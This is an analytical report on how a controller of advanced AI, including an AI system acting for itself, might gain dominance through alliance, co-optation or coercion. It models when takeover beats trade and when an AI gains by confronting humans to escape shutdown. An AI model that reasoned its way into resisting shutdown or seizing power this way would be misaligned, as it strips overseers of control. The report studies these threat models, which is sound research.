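# How a controller of advanced AI could gain dominance: alliance, co-optation or coercion

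## What dominance means and three ways to gain it

Several AI companies in the United States say openly that they want to build systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work, and some groups in other countries want the same. AI governance researchers disagree widely about what would happen if one of these developers, or the government behind it, got far ahead of everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects the first builder of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in every field) to gain overwhelming power over all others. Another expects superintelligence to escape human control, whoever builds it. The third expects AI to take over much human work but leave economies and the balance of power between states recognisable.

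The dispute is partly about technology and partly about who could make others comply and who would have agreed to it. In this report, the controller is whoever decides what the most capable AI systems do, whether a person, a group, a company, a state or an AI system acting for itself. The controller may not be the one who built the systems. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes the size of the group that works on an AI project from the size of the group that controls it. A laboratory may employ thousands of people but be controlled by five. She adds that the copies of an AI could together outproduce the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different owners would use them for different ends.

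### Having the means and using them

Dominance here means the ability to get one's way on what one cares about against the combined opposition of everyone else, and to keep that ability. It is close to "decisive strategic advantage", a term Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition: a lead in technology and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Later writers emphasized the resulting position rather than the advantages themselves. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a version in which the holder can indefinitely get the results it wants "across all levers of power". In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) require that no other actor can effectively challenge the holder.

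Dominance as defined above asks for a little less than "all levers". A company that cared only about preventing rival AI projects, and could enforce that against every government at once, would be dominant even if it never set a tax rate. (It might not stay so modest, of course.)

Any such advantage is relative to what rivals have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might be useless for that today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point about rival AI projects, using invented capability levels. A state at level 30 is in a very different position if its competitors are at 15 than if they are only slightly behind. *Decisive strategic advantage* also notes that the power to destroy is much easier to gain than the power to dominate.

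Having the means to dominate is also different from using them. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the result of using them a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Patell and Guest use a harsher word, "trampling", for a state's use of its advantage to end another country's existence as a sovereign power.

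The usual historical example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an account of Bostrom's argument, notes that Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both at times favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the United States did not fight one. The example is shaky, though. A commenter under KatjaGrace's summary objects that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so a few atomic bombs might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. If that is right, the United States did not have a decisive advantage.

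The blog series *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts "plausible political will" as part of the advantage, because a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly be decisive. Its example is a pathogen that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might find acceptable but a democracy would not. Including will is sensible when forecasting what a particular actor will do, but it works less well for understanding how everyone else will react. Other governments can sometimes observe capabilities but have to guess at intentions, which change with the people in office. This report therefore uses "dominance" to mean the ability alone, whether or not its holder would use it.

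Willingness to seek dominance may also differ by type of controller. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom says human leaders hold back because they are averse to risking everything on a gamble, their coalitions can split, and the moral harm and financial cost would be enormous. He thinks an AI system would face fewer of these constraints.

Patell and Guest call it "not at all clear" whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage, because the holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept. That requires several demanding technical conditions to be met at the same time.

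### Who the controller might be

A state already has an army, courts, taxes, territory and legal power over the companies inside its borders, but it tends to lack unity of purpose. Forethought's essay argues that if the United States led, American firms would compete to sell their technology abroad, the government would have to block sales that its own economy profits from, and many citizens would object to shutting out friendly democracies. An alliance of states has more resources than a single state, but it also depends on more governments, any of which can change its mind.

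A company, by contrast, has the models, the specialist staff and a chain of command, and Forethought expects it to coordinate internally better than a country does. But it has little physical capital. Forethought estimates the world's stock of productive physical capital at roughly $400 trillion, so a company that spent $1 trillion a year buying it would still own only a small share after a decade. Its government would also have strong security reasons to step in.

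The distinction between those two can be unclear. Patell and Guest note that the US government has made awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI, and that governments may grow closer to AI companies. Foreign rivals may also assume that a company has close ties to its government when it has few. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as an extension of American state power.

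A faction is a small group of people inside a government or company who direct its AI towards their own ends. Their authority comes from the institution, through an office, a budget or administrative access, for example, and they can lose all of it as soon as their colleagues find out. They also have few people and no mandate. Historically, that has been a severe handicap because most of what an institution does depends on staff who may refuse, but AI workers that obeyed one leader would weaken that check.

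An AI system acting for itself would have speed, skill and the possibility of running in many copies, but it would lack citizenship, legal title to anything and, at the start, a machine of its own, so somebody else could switch it off. Dialogue Review describes such a system as a single coherent entity, free of the internal splits that trouble human movements. That is an assumption, and KatjaGrace's remark about copies serving different owners is a reason to doubt it in at least some cases.

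### Two tests for three routes

Whichever of these is the controller, it can seek the cooperation of others in three ways. These differ in whose consent the controller seeks and whether it makes refusal worse than it would otherwise have been.

In a voluntary alliance, the controller seeks the consent of the other party itself, which gains from joining and faces no added penalty for refusing. In co-optation, the controller wins over key people with private rewards or positions, without the consent of those they govern or represent. In coercion, the controller uses force or threatens to make the other party worse off if it refuses.

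Belmora is an invented country with four million people and no AI developer of its own. The controller is a foreign company. Belmora's present situation has a score of 100 points.

The company offers Belmora AI services for its tax office, hospitals and port. The contract would raise Belmora from 100 to 120 after fees. Belmora's parliament debates the contract in public and votes for it. If it had voted no, Belmora would have stayed at 100, and the company would have done nothing in response.

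Two years later the company wants an exclusive thirty-year contract to hold all public records. That would leave Belmora at 80, and parliament would reject it. So the company gives shares in a subsidiary to three ministers who can sign without a vote. They sign, which leaves them better off but makes the country worse off.

A new government annuls that contract and restores the original terms. But by now Belmora has dismissed its clerks and scrapped its old software. The company demands a lease of the country's main port at a nominal rent, which would reduce Belmora to 70, and threatens to stop all services that night if the government refuses. With a year's notice, Belmora could rebuild its systems and end up at about 90. A sudden stop would put it at 40, so the government signs the lease.

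| What the company does | Who agrees | Belmora if it accepts | Belmora if it refuses | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers services | Parliament, in public | 120 | 100 | Voluntary alliance |
| Pays ministers for an exclusive contract | Three ministers | 80 | 120 | Co-optation |
| Threatens a cut-off to get the port | The government, under threat | 70 | 40 (at least 90 without the threat) | Coercion |

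The last row shows where the second test becomes difficult to apply. "Worse than it would otherwise be" needs a baseline, and people can reasonably disagree about what it should be. Belmora's own decision to scrap its systems accounts for the fall from 100 to 90. That fall reflects dependence, which makes coercion easier but is not itself coercion. The company caused the fall from 90 to 40. But suppose the company had priced its services below cost so that Belmora would scrap the old systems. The company would then be partly responsible for the first ten points as well, and it would be unclear whether the baseline should be 90 or 100.

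Mixed cases are also common. If the company had threatened to ruin the three ministers instead of paying them, that would have been coercion, even though it targeted only three people. A minister who signs a contract openly, with a mandate from voters and no private reward, has not been co-opted just because only one person signed it.

Coercion doesn't require dominance either. The company in the example can coerce one small country over one port and still be powerless against a large country. Even nuclear weapons give only partial protection. Sam Winter-Levy told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that nuclear deterrence "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion".

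### Lawful and peaceful, but not voluntary

Nobody in Belmora fired a shot, and it is easy to write the story so that nobody broke a law. The country's rules on ministers' outside interests might be lax. The service contract might allow the company to suspend work without notice. The exclusive contract and the port lease would then be lawful and peaceful, and Belmora would still not have joined either of them voluntarily. (The reverse also happens. A willing buyer who gets AI chips in breach of export controls is acting voluntarily and unlawfully.)

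The same gap can exist at the scale of the whole world. Forethought's essay examines whether a leading country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without aggression or breaking international norms. If it could, the countries left behind would not have consented to that advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of an enforceable treaty that creates one shared international AI project and punishes any country that defects. Such a treaty could give its leading members a decisive advantage without open violence. Though legal, it would be coercive for a government that would have preferred to stay out and signed to escape the punishments.

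Whether an offer is a voluntary alliance or coercion depends on what happens to a country that refuses it. Amadori and colleagues quote the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests that once the United States is clearly going to win the race to superintelligence, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference. He argues that they will accept because "their only option is to come to the table". If a country that refused could simply carry on with weaker AI of its own, the deal would be a voluntary alliance, and a rather generous one. But many who expect such a victory also expect the winner to shut down all other AI programmes by threat or attack. If refusing would lead to that, the deal is coercive however good its terms are.

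### Outside options and missing capacity

A party's outside option is what it gets if it refuses the deal on offer. The refusal column in the table lists Belmora's outside options. The voluntary alliance had to offer Belmora more than its outside option. The bribe only had to benefit the ministers, whatever Belmora's outside option was. The threat made Belmora's outside option worse.

An outside option can also get worse without any threats. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states, predicts that countries without their own AI will risk falling behind and have to accept the hazards of relying on foreign suppliers. Such a country may find next year's deal hard to refuse, even if the controller means it no harm.

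The controller has an alternative of its own, which is to trade and compete within existing rules. The more it expects to gain that way, the less it has to gain from force or bribery.

A controller turns to other people because of a capacity constraint, which is a shortage of labour, weapons, production, information or time that limits what it can do alone. *Against racing to AGI* describes the view that military strength mainly depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. On that view, brilliant designs are worth little without factories. Forethought similarly argues that no country could now produce advanced chips by itself without a massive short-term loss of productivity. Time is also limited, since leading projects in the historical cases that KatjaGrace's summary mentions were a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

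A constraint of this kind gives other people something to sell or withhold, but it may not last. Another exchange under KatjaGrace's summary concerns Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an American empire with a few hundred Spaniards. One commenter replies that the real numbers were far larger because many local rebels joined them, wrongly assuming they would still be favoured afterwards. The Spaniards needed these allies to win, but much less after that. For a controller of advanced AI, the questions are therefore which route it has reason to choose, given what it lacks and what others could get by refusing, and when it becomes able to switch to a different one.

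## When taking over pays better than trading

A controller that could try to seize power usually has something to lose by trying, because it is already doing well out of trade. Whether the attempt is worth the risk depends on its chance of success, *p*, and on how much it values success, failure and its best lawful alternative (trading and competing within existing rules). The attempt pays if

*p* × (value of success) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failure) > value of the best lawful alternative.

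Solving this for *p* gives the chance of success at which the controller breaks even:

break-even chance = (lawful alternative − failure) ÷ (success − failure).

### An example with numbers

Suppose the world's output is 100 units and the controller is a company whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's. Lawful trade brings it 40 units. A successful takeover would destroy part of the economy and leave the company with 90 units, while a failed one would leave it with nothing. If the company values every unit equally, a takeover attempt has a higher expected return than trade when its chance of success is above about 44% (40 ÷ 90).

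Most people value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, since the first few keep them alive and the last few buy luxuries. A common model sets value equal to the square root of resources. Then 40 units have a value of 6.3 and 90 units have a value of 9.5, so more than doubling the company's resources makes it only 50% better off. It now needs a 67% chance of success before it should gamble the 40 it has.

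How much the company could gain by lawful trade matters just as much. If trade brought in 70 units, a takeover would need a 78% chance of success when value is linear in resources, and 88% when value is the square root of resources. If trade brought in only 10 units, a much lower chance would be enough.

| Lawful yield | Break-even chance if value is linear | Break-even chance if value is the square root of resources |
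|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 33% |
| 40 | 44% | 67% |
| 70 | 78% | 88% |

Which column applies depends on the controller. If Bostrom is right that human leaders are averse to risking everything on a gamble, the right-hand column applies to them. The middle column applies to an AI system that wants as much of something as it can get. Some controllers might be more willing to gamble than those in either column. For example, a government that wanted to stop every rival AI project would gain little from stopping half of them. If value rose with the square of resources, a 20% chance of success would be enough to justify attempting a takeover when the lawful yield was 40.

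Valuing failure at zero is also an assumption. In the linear case, with a lawful yield of 40, a controller who could fail undetected and keep 20 units would break even at a 29% chance of success. If failure meant prison or a devastating counter-attack, and the controller valued that at −60, the break-even chance would be 67%.

For wars between states, this calculation has changed over time. In *Fireside Friday* (2023), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that the industrial revolution made wars more destructive while greatly raising the returns on factories and infrastructure. A country that wanted its neighbour's resources could now do better by building more factories and buying the resources. Nuclear weapons pushed in the same direction. The value of success fell and the lawful yield rose, and both changes raise the break-even chance. But this shift depended on particular technologies.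 A controller that could disable its opponents' weapons without damaging their factories would raise the value of success again.

### Carlsmith's five incentives

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes much the same calculation for an AI system acting for itself. He imagines the system comparing its favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", and names five factors that determine its choice.

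| Factor | What it measures | Place in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-takeover satisfaction | How much the AI values its best benign alternative | The lawful yield of 40 |
| Ambition | How much it values the world it would control after succeeding | The 90 for success |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way | A deduction from the 90 |
| Success probability | Its own estimate of its chances | *p* |
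| Failed-takeover aversion | How much it dislikes trying and failing | The 0 for failure |

The simple rule leaves out inhibition. Carlsmith compares an inhibited AI to a person who would like to have the money in a bank but won't steal it. If an AI's dislike of lying and killing took 15 units off the value of success, the AI would need a 53% chance of success, instead of 44%, to prefer taking over.

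He also insists that ambition be judged by the value of the takeover that is actually available. Someone might want to be given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want the same kingdom after destroying it with nuclear weapons. Having allies also reduces the prize, because it must be shared. If the AI could win only by allying with another AI that had different goals, and the two split the 90 units equally, its break-even chance would rise to 89%.

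Carlsmith lists several conditions that must hold before these incentives matter. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, it must consider takeover plans at all, and it must care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to help. An assistant whose only goal is to fetch coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a month. States and companies mostly meet these conditions, though a divided government may struggle to stick to a plan.

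Carlsmith uses the framework to analyze what he regards as the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover. In Bostrom's example, an AI with the goal of making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith thinks the example shows that Bostrom imagines takeover having almost no downside for the AI. If an AI could take over very easily, by many different methods, it could ignore the tiny risk of failure and choose a method that didn't conflict with its inhibitions. Almost any benefit from success would then be enough to make takeover worthwhile.

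But even a small risk can make a takeover not worth attempting. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, and that ruling the world would make it 99.99% sure. If the attempt has a 1% chance of ending with the paperclip destroyed, the AI's overall confidence would fall to about 99%, so it should not try.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had made a version of this point in 2023. In a passage quoted in a comment under Carlsmith's essay, he wrote that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he was not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the odds of failing. Carlsmith agreed that his earlier report had been weak on this point. He wrote that there is no very clean argument for expecting AI systems that could not take over easily to seek power in harmful ways, but that there is a list of challenges, which grows more worrying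 as takeover gets easier.

How easy taking over will become is an open question. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage if progress were extremely fast. But he points out that somewhat weaker AIs would already exist by then, and people could have used them to improve computer security and to monitor their successors.

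That essay also divides the possible remedies into two kinds. "Motivation control" shapes what an AI wants, and so changes its ambition and its inhibitions. "Option control" shapes what it can do, for example by lowering its chance of success or by making the lawful alternative better. Carlsmith compares this to crime, which societies limit both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it's wrong. Both kinds of restraint also apply to human controllers. A head of government who wants to stay in office for life may hold back out of principle, out of fear of the courts, or because a retired leader can expect a comfortable, honoured old age.

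### Why a strong threat can make fighting unnecessary

The other side can raise the lawful yield, treated so far as fixed at 40, by making a better offer. If the controller has an 80% chance of winning, an attempt is worth 72 units to it. Everyone else would be foolish to let the attempt go ahead if they could prevent it by offering the controller 75.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that an offer both sides prefer to fighting exists under very broad conditions. His simplest example has two people dividing $100. A fight costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives each person more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. Such splits exist because fighting would use up $40 that the two could otherwise share.

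Suppose A's chance of winning is *p*, the stakes are worth 1, and the two sides' costs of fighting are *c*A and *c*B. A will accept any share above *p* − *c*A, and B will concede any share below *p* + *c*B. The shares between these two values make up the bargaining range, which exists as long as fighting costs something.

Fearon aimed this at a popular explanation of war, formalised by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, that war can be rational when both sides expect more from fighting than from remaining at peace. Fearon objected that peace can take many forms. Even if both sides prefer war to the present arrangement, we still have to explain why they didn't find a different arrangement that both preferred to war.

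In the earlier example, suppose that a fight destroys 10 of the 100 units whoever wins, that the winner takes the other 90, and that the controller and the rest of the world both value units linearly.

| Controller's chance of winning | What it expects from fighting | What the others expect from fighting | Share for the controller that both sides prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 54 | 36 to 46 |
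| 80% | 72 | 18 | 72 to 82 |
| 95% | 85.5 | 4.5 | 85.5 to 95.5 |
| 100% | 90 | 0 | 90 to 100 |

The range is 10 units wide, the amount fighting would destroy, and its position depends on the controller's chance of winning. At 40%, the existing division of 40 and 60 lies inside the range, so neither side can improve on it by fighting. At 80%, the controller can demand at least 72 units, and the others do better to agree than to fight. If the controller were certain to win and fighting would destroy only one unit, it could demand 99 of the 100.

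So the theory predicts a settlement, but not that it will be fair. Such a settlement is also coercion as the previous section defines it, because the others would have had 60 if the controller had left them alone, but can expect only 18 if they refuse its demand. There may be no fighting, and an outside observer might see only a treaty.

The table also has a less obvious implication. If the controller's chance of winning is below a third, the others expect more than 60 from fighting, so they are the ones who gain by threatening it. A company that earned 40% of world output but could easily lose a fight with its government would have good reason to expect a new tax. The 40–60 split is safe from both sides only when the controller's chance of winning lies between 33% and 44%. (Real arrangements are sturdier than that, since laws and habits make it costly to reopen them.)

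Fearon's argument requires three assumptions. First, both sides recognise that there is one true chance of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Second, neither side prefers a gamble to a sure outcome worth the same on average. Third, the stakes are divisible. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such a taste for gambling, though Hitler may have. He notes that states can make stakes divisible by paying each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or by linking one dispute to another. Control of the single most capable AI system looks harder to divide than land, but its owners could in principle share the income or take turns in charge.

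Sharing control this way depends on trusting the other side to keep its word. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible stakes are really commitment problems, where one side will later have reason to break the deal. The same problem arises when power is shifting, because a side that expects to grow stronger may later reopen the deal.

Disagreement about who would win can also hide the range of acceptable deals. Suppose the controller believes that it has an 80% chance of winning and the others believe that it has 40%. It will then refuse anything below 72, and they will refuse to concede more than 46. The two sides could in principle share their estimates, but the controller has reason to exaggerate its strength and may be unable to prove it without revealing methods that the others could then defend against. Even honest estimates might differ a great deal, because nobody has fought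 a war with these systems. *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke's reply to Fearon, argues that such conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance.

### Barnett's case for trade

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied to Carlsmith's framework that it seemed to miss the main reason he was less worried than most about AI takeover, which is that he thinks trade usually beats conquest even for an agent able to conquer. (He is not the Barnett who wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* with Scher.) An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, get rich and buy an enormous number of paperclips.

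Barnett gives several reasons why violence would be a worse plan. Wars use up resources that both sides could have kept. Everyone whose goals would suffer has a motive to fight back, including other AIs with no particular loyalty to humans. The plan might leak, or the AI might lose and face severe punishment. He also thinks a war of world conquest, if one happened, would more likely pit some humans and AIs against other humans and AIs than AIs against humans.

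Barnett's most interesting argument is that trade could be better for an AI even when takeover would be easy. In the thread under Carlsmith's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that Barnett was simply denying that takeover would be easy. Barnett said he was not, and that even an easy takeover could leave an AI one paperclip worse off than trade would. As opponents become weaker, they are easier to defeat, but an AI also gains less from defeating them because they are no longer in the way.

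Fearon's reasoning supports half of this. If fighting involves any loss, some compromise is better than fighting, however strong the controller is. But in the table, a sure winner would accept only a compromise that gives it at least 90 units, while Barnett describes a world in which it goes on trading at something like market prices. Barnett's outcome requires a reason for the stronger party to keep to laws that it could rewrite at will. Thompson's trade-or-steal model addresses whether the stronger party might gain by leaving the weaker party enough to trade with.

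Barnett also argues from experience that if having different values from powerful neighbours were enough to provoke conquest, there would have been far more attempts at it. He points out that almost nobody fully shares his own values, yet nobody has violently disempowered him. This is good evidence that different values don't always lead to war, but weaker evidence about a controller with a decisive advantage, because hardly anyone in history has had a 44% chance of taking over the world. Where the gap in power was wide, as in the colonial conquests, the stronger side often did attack. Barnett answers that those wars were between societies with no legal system in common, and that the colonisation of Africa probably didn't pay. But if Europeans colonised Africa even though it didn't pay, a calculation of costs and benefits is a poor guide to what conquerors will do.

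Three other replies to Barnett fit directly into the expected-gains rule.

One reply is that the damage from a war may be tiny beside the prize, but this works only if the AI's lawful share of the prize would be small. An AI that expects to build an industry around the Sun might regard fifty years of rebuilding on Earth as negligible. Suppose the prize is a million units, a war destroys ten of them, and lawful trade would eventually bring the AI 40% of the total. The AI still needs a 40% chance of success for war to be the better choice. Making the damage negligible lowers the required chance only from 44% to 40%, because the AI risks its lawful share by going to war, and that share grows along with the prize.

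Another is that a lead may not last. If humans were about to learn how to build AI systems that reliably served them, a system with other goals might have the advantage only briefly. Its lawful prospects would then be much worse than its present income suggested. If they were worth 10 units instead of 40, an 11% chance of success would be enough for it to attack. The same goes for a company whose rivals are about to catch up. Barnett accepts that this is a real problem, more serious than the other reasons people have given him for expecting a sudden and violent takeover. He hopes flexible institutions would let newly powerful parties rise without a revolt.

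The remaining reply is that people who hold weapons often take things from people who hold wealth. A government might tax or confiscate the 40 units an AI had earned by honest work. If the AI expected a 50% chance of losing everything, its lawful alternative would be worth 20 units and its break-even chance would fall to 22%. In this case, the weaker party's conduct threatens the peace. To make a powerful AI prefer trade, governments would have to make its property safe, and at present an AI system cannot own any.

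RobertM, another commenter under Carlsmith's essay, is even more pessimistic. He expects the best benign alternative to be worth close to zero to such a system, because its values would have almost no overlap with human ones. If he is right, the system would have little to lose by attempting a takeover. A 2.2% chance of success would justify the attempt if the system could gain only 2 units lawfully. Most of his disagreement with Barnett is about how much the system could gain lawfully, which depends partly on how its goals turn out and partly on what the law allows it to own.

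Kokotajlo objected instead that Barnett had only ruled out violence. He imagined AIs that bribe politicians to legalise the waste heat from self-replicating factories, which then spread across the ocean floor and boil the oceans. When Barnett said he would call that violent and unlawful, Kokotajlo replied that the bribes could just as well be legal lobbying. The example is deliberately extreme, but it is a case of co-optation. Co-optation destroys less than war and gives the victims less warning, so it can raise both the value of success and the chance of it. Barnett had conceded that his argument didn't cover a lawful and peaceful transfer of control.

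### A formal model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives an exact condition under which a single AI system gains by confronting a single human authority. The AI earns one unit of reward in each time step that it runs. In each step, there is a fixed chance, *s*, that the humans shut it down permanently. The AI can instead confront them, losing *C* units of reward once. Confrontation always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown.

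The AI also discounts the future. Each step counts for a fraction, γ, of the step before. A system with γ = 0.99 is patient, and one with γ = 0.5 hardly looks beyond the next few steps. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

value of cooperating = 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *s*))

value of confronting = γ ÷ (1 − γ) − *C*.

The AI does better by confronting if that is worth more than cooperating. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown in each step, cooperating is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − *C*, where *C* is the loss from confronting, so the AI should confront whenever *C* is below 48.75. That threshold is high because running undisturbed forever would be worth 100, and a 1% risk at every step removes about half of that. A less patient system, with γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, would confront only if *C* were below 3.74. If *C* were zero and the risk were 1%, any system with γ above about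 0.91 would confront.

Saklakov then lets the humans choose whether to trust the AI or try to shut it down first. Both sides know each other's incentives. He argues that if the AI would gain or break even by confronting the humans, no stable peace is possible, because they will anticipate betrayal and strike. If the AI would lose, peace can be an equilibrium, but he also describes the situation as a security dilemma in which mutual attack is a second equilibrium.

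The condition follows from the assumptions, so it is only as reliable as they are. Changing one assumption at a time, while keeping γ at 0.99, shows how much each matters.

| Assumption | Highest cost at which confrontation pays |
|---|---|
| Saklakov's example, with a 1% chance of shutdown | 48.75 |
| The chance of shutdown is 0.1% | 8.0 |
| The chance of shutdown is 10% | 89.8 |
| Confrontation succeeds 60% of the time, and failure means shutdown | 9.2 |
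| After a shutdown, others serve the AI's goals at half the rate | 23.9 |
| Success doubles the AI's reward in every later step | 147.75 |

Of these assumptions, certain success favors the would-be conqueror most. Even if fighting itself caused no losses, the AI in the example would need a 51% chance of winning, similar to the threshold in the simple rule. Assuming that shutdown is worth nothing to the AI also favors fighting, because an AI that cared about some result in the world, and trusted others to keep producing it, would have less reason to care who did the work.

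However, the model also understates the value of taking over, because it gives the AI the same reward per step before and after it does so. The AI's only motive is therefore safety. Success would be worth more to an AI that wanted more resources, or to a human controller who wanted power.

Although the chance of shutdown is treated as fixed, humans will use the off switch more readily if they grow suspicious, which gives the AI more reason to disable it. A rise in the chance of shutdown from 1% to 10% nearly doubles what the AI would give up to disable the switch. Saklakov mentions this feedback but keeps the AI's incentive constant when he analyses the game.

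His equilibrium result also requires the humans to know whether the AI would gain by fighting, but he later argues in the same paper that checking this could be computationally intractable for a complex system. Humans who are unsure might trust an AI that intends to attack, or attack one that doesn't.

He further claims that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals include no objection to harming or overpowering humans, will almost always have an incentive to confront them. He relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about what optimal agents do under most possible reward functions. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems and uses Turner's as one of its two main examples. Saklakov's own formulas are also less sweeping than his claim, because in them an AI with no objection to harming people still cooperates if it is impatient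 or would lose a lot by fighting. His contrasting result, that an aligned AI never confronts humans, holds because he represents alignment as an enormous penalty for confrontation.

For the choice between trade and force, the model's most important omission is that nobody can make an offer. Suppose that the AI with γ = 0.99 would lose 10 units in a confrontation. Fighting is worth 89 and cooperating is worth 50.25, so the model predicts conflict. But if the humans cut the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, cooperating would be worth 91 and the AI would prefer peace. A bargain therefore exists, much as Fearon's argument would suggest. But the AI would have to believe the promise, and the humans would have to give up most of their power to switch off a system that they had good reason to distrust.

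## Why a stronger party might leave the weaker something

Barnett's case for trade still needs a reason why a controller that is certain to win a fight would pay for things it could take. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, looks for such reasons in the economics of bandits and kings. His controller is a superintelligent AI that acts for itself and gives human welfare no weight. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc to do so, but people own the zinc.

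### Trade under a working government

In Thompson's first game, humans are still strong enough to punish the AI. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, the humans can either do nothing or accept a loss to take the zinc back and impose a sanction, such as a fine, a cap on the AI's electricity and computing power, or the loss of its internet access. Thompson ranks the payoffs without giving them values, so the numbers below are one set that fits his ranking.

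| AI's move | Humans' response | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | None | 5 | 5 |
| Steal | Do nothing | 8 | −6 |
| Steal | Sanction | −10 | −3 |

The game can be solved by starting with the last move. If the AI steals the zinc, the humans lose 3 by imposing a sanction and 6 by doing nothing, so they impose it. The AI can work this out in advance, so it compares the 5 it would get from trading with the −10 it would get from stealing, and it trades.

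Now suppose that a sanction costs the humans 9 instead of 3. They would rather lose 6 than 9, so they let the theft pass, and the AI steals because 8 is more than 5. A harsher punishment wouldn't help. Even a sanction that cost the AI 1,000 would deter nothing if the humans were not going to impose it. (A government that expected many more thefts might punish one at a loss to deter the rest, but this game has only one round.)

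This is close to the world Barnett describes. It depends on a government that can hurt the AI without suffering more than it can bear, a condition that Thompson's three extensions remove.

### Rivals to flee to

In the first extension, several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and the game repeats forever. Nobody can punish the local AI, but people can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI now has a third option, which Thompson calls skimming. It can take enough to be worthwhile but not enough to make people leave. If it ever steals everything, they leave permanently.

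Let *S* be what the AI gains by stealing everything once, *s* what it can get in each later period after people have left, and *T* what it gets in every period by skimming. Let δ be the weight that it gives to the next period, like γ in Saklakov's model. It skims if

δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left-hand side is the discounted loss from having less to take tomorrow, and the right-hand side is the extra the AI would get today by stealing everything. With *S* = 50, *T* = 25 and *s* = 5, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.56. It never trades, because Thompson assumes that it values paying the market price less than any of the three kinds of taking.

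This protection works only if there is a rival that takes less, which Thompson assumes. He suggests that the rival might need less zinc, be kinder or be better at stealing. The rivals must also not collude. A larger problem is that an AI too strong for any government to punish may also be strong enough to close its border. East Germany was far weaker than a superintelligence, yet it walled in most of its citizens for nearly thirty years. Even with an open border, the protection covers only what can move, such as software and skilled people, and not fixed assets such as a zinc mine.

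### The monopolist's best rate of taking

In the second extension, people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows his argument from the economist Mancur Olson. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) describes the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who in the 1920s taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most of Feng's subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits, which puzzled Olson because Feng robbed them continuously, while the bandits soon moved on.

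Olson argues that a bandit who settles down and monopolises theft in a territory has an "encompassing interest" in it. He takes a share of what his victims produce, so he loses when they stop producing. He will therefore leave them enough to make work worthwhile, protect them from other thieves, and pay for roads or courts if these raise output enough.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this into a formal model, which Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate compactly. The ruler picks a rate of taking, *t*, and an amount of spending on public services, *G*, to maximise

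*t* × *Y* − *G*,

where *Y* is total output, which falls as *t* rises and grows with *G*. At the best rate, a small increase in *t* reduces output by just enough to cancel the gain from taking a larger share.

Suppose that public services are fixed and that people would produce 100 units if they kept everything. Output falls by one unit for each percentage point that the controller takes, so *Y* = 100 × (1 − *t*), where *Y* is output and *t* is the share the controller takes.

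| Share taken | Output | Controller gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |
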